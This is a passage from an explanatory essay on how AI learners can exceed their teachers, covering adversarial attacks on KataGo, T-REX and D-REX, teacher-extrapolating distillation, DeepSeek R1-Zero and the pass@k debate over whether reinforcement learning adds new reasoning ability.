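Self-play can also leave serious gaps in games where it works extremely well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the self-taught Go program KataGo. They trained an adversary through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of copying it.

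The adversary took less than 14 percent as much computing power to train as KataGo, but won more than 97 percent of their games when KataGo played at a superhuman setting. Even amateurs could beat the adversary. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group of its stones, and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. More search reduced the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

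KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each:

- **Training on ring positions.** KataGo learned to defeat the original adversary, but a new one won 56 percent of games against its May 2024 network, which was examining 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and beat the December 2023 network 91 percent of the time at a lower search setting.
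- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final defender beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new one, trained with under 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting but only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as much.
- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. It reached top human level and still lost 78 percent of games to an adversary that used a ring.

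The last test showed that the weakness did not depend on the type of network, which makes self-play a more likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that only plays opponents that match its strength and choose moves the same way may never explore positions that would reveal a shared mistake. They also acknowledge that deep learning more generally may be the cause. Their account fits the two-player version of DORA, which beat top humans but lost about 90 percent of games to a program trained to exploit it. The guarantee for two-player games applies only when self-play has fully converged, and it had not for either KataGo or DORA.

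None of these experiments tested whether human games would have closed the gaps. People can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring, but ordinary games between people might contain few examples of it. Training against more varied opponents might also help. DeepMind had already done this with AlphaStar, training some versions specifically to find weaknesses in the others. In the smaller StarCraft experiment, adding these opponents raised the main program's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. However, DeepMind's online matches did not test how easily a determined opponent could exploit AlphaStar.

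### When a human anchor is worth keeping

Go, chess and shogi are well suited to learning without human games because they combine exact rules, simulation that takes little compute, and only two players with opposed interests. Two-player StarCraft also meets these conditions, yet AlphaStar learned very little without human games because exploration was difficult. That difficulty may be temporary. Once a learner can carry out many different strategies well, its developers could reduce the penalty for departing from human play and see whether it finds better strategies. Vinyals and colleagues kept the penalty throughout training, so nobody can tell from their results whether it eventually held AlphaStar back.

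Diplomacy programs have reason to stay close to human play as long as people are in the game, because people's conventions help determine which moves are good, and more self-play would not reveal those conventions. Even so, the best programs imitated people only loosely when choosing their own moves and relied on the game's score to judge which moves were worth making.

Searching for a formal proof is more like StarCraft, since human examples mainly help with exploration. A financial analysis has some of Diplomacy's difficulty, because its value depends partly on what readers do with it. Unlike Diplomacy, though, it has no final score to learn from.

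## How learners surpass the teachers they learn from

A learner can become better than its demonstrators even without a final score to train on, as researchers have shown in chess, Atari games and simulated driving. The simplest method changes only how a trained model chooses its outputs. Other methods add something to the demonstrations, such as a ranking, a few facts about what is good, or a second model for comparison. How much the learner improves with these methods depends largely on the information that addition provides.

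### Averaging out errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game and never saw a board or the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500.

Zhang and colleagues first prove that plain imitation can't beat the best teacher. If many players contribute equally to the record, a model that matches it exactly plays as if it picked a player at random for each move. The average quality of its moves is therefore the average across all the players, which can't be higher than the best player's.

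Developers can change this after training with a setting called the temperature. At temperature τ, a model chooses each option with probability proportional to

p^(1/τ),

where p is the probability it learned. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities alone, and a temperature close to 0 makes the model choose the most probable option almost every time.

Suppose that in some position players find the one good move 40 percent of the time and play each of six blunders 10 percent of the time. A model that imitates them exactly plays the good move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, 73 percent at temperature 0.5, and nearly always as the temperature approaches 0. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, and the good move wins without a majority because the mistakes are split among six blunders.

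At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500, but neither surpassed its teachers at temperature 1. Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. According to estimates from the chess program Stockfish, the low temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably and then making one serious blunder.

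The result also suggests that, at a lower sampling temperature, AlphaGo's human-trained network might have lost fewer games to the copy trained to win.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 differs from one rated 2,000 in more than random mistakes. They also found that the stronger group's moves varied less, at least in positions that came up often enough to compare.

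A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the teachers share. A model that matched the demonstrator who uses methods A and B and then ran at a very low temperature would use A every time, and would solve slightly fewer problems than the demonstrator. A strategy that nobody uses gets no votes. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

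Even if training on an imitation-derived reward limits a policy to matching experts exactly, developers can still lower its temperature, as they can with any policy, and may get results from it that exact matching would not produce.

### Combining what different people know

The players in the chess experiments all attempted the same task. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied teachers who know different things. They built a set of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on paragraphs generated from each expert's beliefs. When each of 100 experts knew only 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the voting effect again helped the model, which answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

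People often share the same false beliefs, but a model can still learn the right answer if those who know a subject write about it more. Suppose 90 people share a misconception and 10 specialists know better. If everyone writes one paragraph on the subject, 90 paragraphs contain the misconception and 10 contain the correct answer. If each specialist writes 20 paragraphs and everyone else still writes one, there are 200 correct paragraphs and 90 mistaken ones.

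Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who each knew as little as 1 percent of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they tended strongly enough to write about what they knew. However, the experts appear to have made their errors independently, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate a model would be when most people are wrong in the same way.

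The hardest questions required two facts known by different experts. For example, one expert might know which country a person comes from, and another might know that country's capital. A model that learned from both could name the capital of the person's country, although neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model 80,000 examples of two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge, and tested it on combinations that crossed between experts. It got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60 percent right.

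This is a clear case of a model answering questions that none of its teachers could answer. The answers were new, but someone had supplied each fact they required, and the training examples had shown how to combine two facts. A model might combine expert reasoning in a similar way, for example by applying a technique from one mathematician's proofs to a problem that another mathematician had failed to solve. Abreu and colleagues did not test anything that open-ended, and they say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

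### Learning from ranked attempts

If someone has ranked a set of demonstrations from worst to best, a learner can look for what the better ones have more of and then try to produce even more of it. T-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, does this in two stages. It first trains a neural network to give each moment of an attempt a reward, so that better attempts have higher totals. If R(a) and R(b) are the totals for attempts a and b, the network's estimate of the probability that b is better is

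exp R(b) / (exp R(a) + exp R(b)).

Training adjusts the rewards to make the known ranking as probable as possible. A policy is then trained by reinforcement learning to maximize those rewards. The ranking rules out a reward of zero for everything, which fits any unranked set of demonstrations but scores every attempt the same.

Rankings can remove a demonstrator's bias. In a thousand solutions, the demonstrator with methods A and B would produce about 594 successes and 396 failures using A, and 9 successes and 1 failure using B. If someone ranks every success above every failure, B ranks above A in 3,564 pairs (9 × 396) and below it in 594. If the reward depends only on the method, the best-fitting reward is therefore higher for B than for A by log 6, or about 1.8. A policy trained on this reward would use B every time and solve 90 percent of the problems. The demonstrator's strong preference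 for A affects how many pairs there are to learn from, but not which method gets the higher reward.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For most games, they recorded 12 attempts by partly trained game-playing programs and ranked the attempts by score, but hid the scores from the reward network. The resulting policy beat the best attempt in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably have done somewhat worse.

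The rankings did not have to be very accurate. When paid workers watched pairs of recordings and chose the better one, their choices agreed with the true scores 63 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test with recordings of human novices, it beat the best novice in three of five games.

### Rankings made with noise

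Demonstrations often come without a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) describe a method for generating one, called D-REX, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They train a policy to copy the demonstrator, then make it act at random some of the time. They assume that more random actions make the policy worse, so they rank attempts with fewer random actions higher and apply T-REX to the ranking.

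D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. These included two simulated robots, one of which ran about five times as far as its demonstrator by the task's measure. The Atari scores for both methods were:

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
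| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

A reward that only favoured staying alive might explain some of these gains, since random actions tend to end a game early. Brown and colleagues checked this by training a policy on a fixed reward for every moment of play. D-REX did better than this policy in every game except Pong.

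They also prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

J is the average total of the true reward, so the left side is how far the demonstrator falls below the best policy. On the right, d measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and e is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment. The discount factor γ is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each moment's true reward is between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. For the inequality to hold, even if training goes perfectly, the demonstrator must then be more than 2 points below the best policy if e is 0.01, and more than 20 points below if e is 0.1.

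A learner that doesn't meet the condition may still succeed. Developers can't check the condition in advance, because both sides of it depend on the true reward. But it helps explain why poor demonstrators are the easiest to surpass, and most demonstrators in these experiments were poor. Expert mathematicians and analysts leave less room for improvement, and a reward for judging their written reasoning might well have larger errors than one for judging a video game.

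D-REX is also less suited than T-REX to a demonstrator with a consistent bias. For example, a policy that copies the demonstrator might use method A 99 percent of the time and method B 1 percent. If half its choices are made at random instead, it uses B about 25 percent of the time. D-REX ranks the noisiest attempts lowest, where B is most common, so the learned reward counts against B. Comparing attempts with different amounts of noise can teach D-REX that careful play is better than careless play, but not that the demonstrator's preference for A is a mistake.

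In one comparison, Ho and Ermon's method surprisingly beat the demonstrator, though it aims only to match it. On a one-legged hopping robot, the method scored 2,700, while the best demonstration scored 1,168. One possible reason is that the method's reward is always positive, so a robot that stays upright longer collects more of it. If so, the improvement came from a feature of the reward formula that happened to suit the task.

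### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire's method from 2007 can improve on an expert without any ranking. In Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, the developer lists features of behaviour and states whether more or less of each is better, but doesn't know how much each one matters. The true reward is some weighted sum of the features, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert:

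v* = max over policies of min over weights of [V(policy) − V(expert)],

where V is the average total reward under a given set of weights.

The algorithm treats this as a game. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. Its final policy is a random choice among the policies from all the rounds. With enough rounds and examples of the expert's behaviour, the final policy's true value is very likely to be at least V(expert) + v*, minus a small error. Since v* is never negative, the learner does at least about as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

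Syed and Schapire tried this in a simulation of driving on a three-lane highway. The features stated that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad:

| Expert | Expert's driving | Learner's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Fast but indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions a second | Fast, 0.5 collisions a second |
| Slow, and trying to crash | Slow, 2.23 collisions a second, 8 departures from the road | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |
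| None | None | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |

An older algorithm that matched the expert's features copied both experts' driving, crashes included.

The learner with the terrible expert drove just like the learner with no expert, so its driving came entirely from the developer's knowledge of the features. The fast expert did make a difference. Speed might be all that matters, so the learner had to stay at top speed to be sure of doing no worse than this expert. It couldn't go any faster than the expert, so the guaranteed improvement, v*, was zero, but it still cut collisions by more than half.

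If the developer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert, as in the earlier example that listed both the share of problems solved and the share failed.

Developers know some features of good reasoning. A financial analysis, for example, is better with fewer arithmetic errors and fewer misquoted figures. A learner could make fewer of both than its experts, even without information about how much each matters. But developers can tell little from these features about whether the central argument is right, and they would find it hard to predict whether making an analysis longer or more unusual would improve it.

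### Amplifying a teacher's signal

When the teacher is a language model, developers can compute the exact probability it assigns to each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the reward for each token is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. An ideal critic would give the same reward, so the student with the highest expected reward is an exact copy of the teacher.

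Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, change this by bringing in a reference model, usually the student before training. They reward each answer with λ times log(π_T / π_ref), where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_ref the reference model's, and subtract the student's KL divergence from the reference. The best policy is then

π ∝ π_T · (π_T / π_ref)^(λ − 1).

At λ = 1, the student copies the teacher. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the teacher from the reference.

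Suppose a general language model uses method B 20 percent of the time, and training it with a reward for correct answers produces a teacher that uses B 60 percent of the time. The best student uses B 70 percent of the time with λ = 1.25 and 90 percent with λ = 2. But if the teacher had learned the demonstrator's habits and used B only 1 percent of the time, the best student with λ = 1.25 would use it less than half a percent of the time. The formula extends the change from the general model to the teacher, whether or not that change was an improvement.

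In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the change was an improvement. They took a 4-billion-parameter model and made two teachers from it by reinforcement learning, one rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and the other for code that passed its tests. They then trained the original model as the student:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
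| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student with λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student with λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

*Scores are average percentages on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.*

A single student trained with both teachers also beat each teacher in that teacher's own subject, with averages of 47.7 and 62.0. Extra training alone doesn't explain the advantage, since another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9. Still, the gains are modest: the mathematics tests have 120 problems in total, so two percentage points amount to between two and three more problems solved on an average attempt.

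A λ of 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and lowered the scores. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a few tokens that have extremely high ratios for reasons unrelated to quality, which a student will learn to produce if the reward is strong enough. In *REOPD*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of training and found that the best λ depends on the subject. In mathematics, λ = 1.25 scored 47.5 percent and plain distillation scored 46.3. In code, λ = 1.25 scored 61.7 percent, plain distillation scored 62.6 and λ = 1.5 scored 63.6. Their own method reduces the exaggeration on tokens where the student and teacher disagree most, though they point out that agreement between the two doesn't show that the teacher is right.

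The method also didn't take small students past a much larger teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 percent in mathematics, λ = 1.25 raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3. Comparing the teacher with a small student only roughly shows what the teacher's training added, because the two differ in many other ways. When Yang and colleagues used an earlier version of the teacher as the reference in a similar test, the students improved further. A stronger teacher isn't always more useful. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested was the least effective for a small student.

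Exaggeration can also spread a teacher's faults. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early about 20 percent of the time, an error their students almost never made. Plain on-policy distillation barely passed the error on within 42 training steps, because its effect on a token grows with the student's own probability of writing that token. But students that already made the error as rarely as about once in a thousand answers did pick it up, and a λ above 1 amplified it. For the same reason, a student may be slow to learn a valuable method that it hardly ever tries.

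A fixed teacher also limits the student, which can move only so far in one direction before the scores become uninformative. In *RISE*, Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026) therefore build a new teacher in every round. They first train the model with a reward for correct answers, then extrapolate the resulting change to create the teacher. This beat training with the correctness reward alone in mathematics, science, programming and multi-step interactive tasks. Each round begins with that reward because, they note, extrapolation amplifies any update, good or bad.

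### Strategies that no demonstration contains

The Q*bert results come closest to showing a learner discover a new strategy. The T-REX policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, mainly by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations contained this trick. The policy found it during 50 million frames of play, in which the game determined the result of each action the policy tried.

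The learned reward favoured the trick partly by luck. Brown and colleagues found that this reward did not track the true score well in Q*bert. It also tracked the score poorly in Hero, where the policy scored zero. The demonstrations alone would not have been enough to tell these cases apart. The researchers could do so because they had the game scores, which they had hidden from the learner.

As Sutton argues, a learner has to come up with a new strategy and also find out that it works. Language models may often be able to do the first. The demonstrator who solves number puzzles using only whole numbers never shows the model a fraction, but its training text includes fractions in textbooks and recipes. The model might well try 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) on the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8. A strategy can therefore be missing from every demonstration and still be a combination of things that people have written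 elsewhere.

Without a check on the answer, it is harder to find out that using fractions works. Lowering the temperature favours whole numbers, because the demonstrator usually uses them. Ranked whole-number solutions contain no evidence about fractions, so a reward learned from them could score fractions high or low. Scaling up the difference between the demonstrator and a general language model would make fractions even rarer. Syed and Schapire's approach would work if the developer's list of good features included whether the answer comes to 24, but that feature would itself be a check on the answer.

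## Rewarding correct answers instead of expert-like reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, with no reward for resembling anyone's reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) justify this choice with an argument close to the critics' objection. They write that when models are trained to replicate human thought, their performance is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", and they can't explore better ways of reasoning that people don't use. DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper that September.

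### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek team skipped this step because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it ran the code on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended, but nothing scored the content of the reasoning. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of its whole group:

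A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Leaving the format reward aside, if 8 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26. A rare success therefore has a large effect, however unfamiliar its reasoning. For example, DeepSeek's training problems included the game of making 24. If only one of 16 attempts found 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) and the rest failed, it would get about +3.9 even if no demonstrator had ever used fractions.

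DeepSeek also used a weak reference penalty, but replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so over 10,400 steps the policy could move far from where it started.

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The two later scores are well above the average for people who enter the competition, but the average entrant is not an expert whose solutions developers would choose for training.

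R1-Zero's chains of thought grew steadily longer. It increasingly checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried alternative approaches, although the researchers did not directly reward any of this. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Guo and colleagues print a solution in which an intermediate version of the model stops in the middle of some algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts the problem again. Longer reasoning probably contributed to the higher scores, since accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum response length late in training.

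### Whether worked solutions would have capped it

R1-Zero shows that a model can improve greatly without worked solutions. That doesn't establish that worked solutions would have held it back. The nearest thing to a test is DeepSeek's other model, R1, which started from the same base model but began with fine-tuning on a few thousand solutions written in a conversational, human style:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Chinese high school olympiad 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
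|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| R1, first stage | Fine-tuning on conversational solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
| R1, second stage | Reinforcement learning added | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| R1, final | More fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

*Scores are percentages.*

The final R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and worse on the other two tests. Its initial training on human-style examples may have had a lasting effect, but the evidence is mixed, and other differences in training could explain the results. For example, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language and later trained it to be helpful in conversation. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores of the first stage to the small number of examples, not to their human style.

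The examples also didn't come from human experts. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and then people and another language model rewrote them to read more naturally. A proper test would train two copies of the base model with the same reward and the same amount of computing power, but start only one of them from experts' own solutions. Until someone runs that test at this scale, the claim that human examples cap performance remains a reasonable hypothesis.

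### How far the comparison with AlphaZero holds

AlphaZero's first games were random, but R1-Zero could solve about one in six AIME problems before its reinforcement learning began. It could do this because its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper's supplement that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose, but the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

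The main paper describes R1-Zero's progress as "self-evolution". The supplement makes a more modest claim, that the base model can already write plausible solutions and reinforcement learning identifies and improves on the good ones.

R1-Zero therefore started from human data but had a reward that didn't depend on human reasoning, which makes it closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaZero. The "Zero" refers to the lack of a fine-tuning stage.

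R1-Zero's reward also used more human knowledge than AlphaZero's. The rules of Go decide the winner of any game, including games unlike any that people have played. R1-Zero could learn mathematics only from questions that came with an answer, and a correct solution earned nothing if the answer key was wrong. This limits a system much less than imitation does, because an answer key can be far more accurate than any one expert, and any method that reaches the answer earns the reward. But this kind of reward can't identify a correct solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

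### Counting successes over many attempts

Because the base model was trained on so much reasoning, R1-Zero's gains could have come from new strategies or from more frequent use of the base model's existing ones. Researchers usually try to distinguish these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, where pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two puzzles, and training makes a model much better at one of them and unable to solve the other:

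| Model | Success per attempt, puzzle 1 | Success per attempt, puzzle 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is eight times as accurate, but the original model solves more puzzles if it gets enough attempts. Its 1 percent chance of solving the second puzzle rises to 92 percent over 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶).

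In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so pass@2 is 50 percent.

A high pass@k for the base model is good evidence that it could already solve a problem, provided it didn't guess. Guessing is a serious concern on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who made 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once.

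A failure is harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. If training then raises its success rate to 1 percent, solving the problem may look like a new ability even though the model could already do it on rare occasions. Any limit on k is also arbitrary. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every proof. Pass@k can therefore show what a model can solve in a given number of attempts, but not what it is incapable of solving.

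### Evidence that training selects existing solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on outcome rewards, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models won when k was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one of their own training runs, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

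| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, where passing the tests by luck is nearly impossible, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

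To account for guessing, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the base model's solutions to the hardest remaining problems it had solved. They found one problem ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution.

They conclude that the training they studied makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but gives it no new ones. They argue that language differs from Go because there are vastly more possible texts than possible games, so a language model has to rely on its pretraining to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from its pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training reinforces what was already likely.

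Copying a stronger model had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every k, which Yue and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns it learned from R1. This complicates the critics' case against imitation, since demonstrations can add more than a reward for correct answers does when the student is much weaker than the demonstrator.

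These were mostly small models and short training runs. The run in the table lasted 450 steps with 8 attempts per question, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400 steps with 16 attempts. In a later talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for Magistral-medium, a model then close to the frontier. They limited their conclusion to reinforcement learning in the open-source community, which they said "may not yet deliver" an equivalent for language models of AlphaGo's 37th move in Go.

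### Why selection can be enough

Even if outcome rewards only select among existing solutions, they can make a model better than its demonstrators. A policy that copied the demonstrator with methods A and B would have a 92 percent chance of using B, the better method, at least once in 256 attempts. Switching entirely to B would therefore barely change pass@256. But it would raise success on a single attempt from 60 to 90 percent, making the policy far better than the demonstrator without adding any new method.

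Selecting among individual steps can also produce complete solutions that the base model would almost never write. Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of 10 percent. It will write the whole proof once in ten billion attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 90 percent, the model will write it about 35 percent of the time. Whether the result counts as a new strategy or a combination of old ones depends partly on how one defines the terms. Results since 2025 on whether training actually builds up solutions like this vary by task.

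### Longer training, tools and the results of 2026

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too soon. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), researchers on a project called ProRL trained models for longer and found that the range of problems the models could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but levelled off on others. The survey suggests that conflicting findings often depend on how well the base model already suits the task.

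*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. When its researchers continued a run for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, even when they ignored formatting in scoring answers. They also tested a base model on 29 school-level problems that it had got wrong when always choosing the most probable token, but that a trained version had got right. Given 64 random attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. But it solved them 23.5 percent of the time on a single random attempt, so they were not far beyond its ability, and the result provides little evidence about hard problems.

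A different reply is that mathematics problems answered in one go are the wrong place to look. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model had to find the director's name before it could look up the nationality. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and fine-tuned another on worked examples for the same questions, then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of this kind:

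| Model | Questions solved at least once | Gained over the base model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| Trained on correct answers | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Five gains against one loss is thin evidence for Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, which neither copy had trained on, the same model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much these counts vary by chance.

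The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. The model trained on correct answers solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that the other never did. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. However, the fine-tuned model's worked examples were built from the dataset's annotations, and an expert's own searches might have taught it more.

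Coverage can also rise in mathematics. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school-level problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that coverage fell. Bangera and Gupta still conclude that training didn't change how the model reasons. As further evidence, they report that simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every stage. But accuracy improved by only about three points, so there may have been little internal change to detect.

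More direct evidence about what training changes comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They worked with a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0 to 19.3 percent with training, and tried to get the same gain from the base model by other means:

| Method | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
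| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever their top choices differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The third method replaced only about 4 percent of the tokens, so most of what training had added was in a few choices, including the habit of opening with a particular word.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes the base model's most probable responses more probable. They sampled the base model's responses with probabilities proportional to p⁴, where p is a response's original probability. Like a low temperature, this favours the most likely responses. It helped a little on easier problems and gave no consistent gain on AIME. So if reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model can already produce, it selects the correct ones, which are often not the most probable.

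The loss of range may also be avoidable. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone.

The evidence favours selection as the main effect of ordinary training runs for small models answering mathematics questions. The evidence is much less clear for long runs and for tasks in which the model acts and sees the results. None of these studies tested a model as large as the strongest models of 2026.

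### AlphaProof

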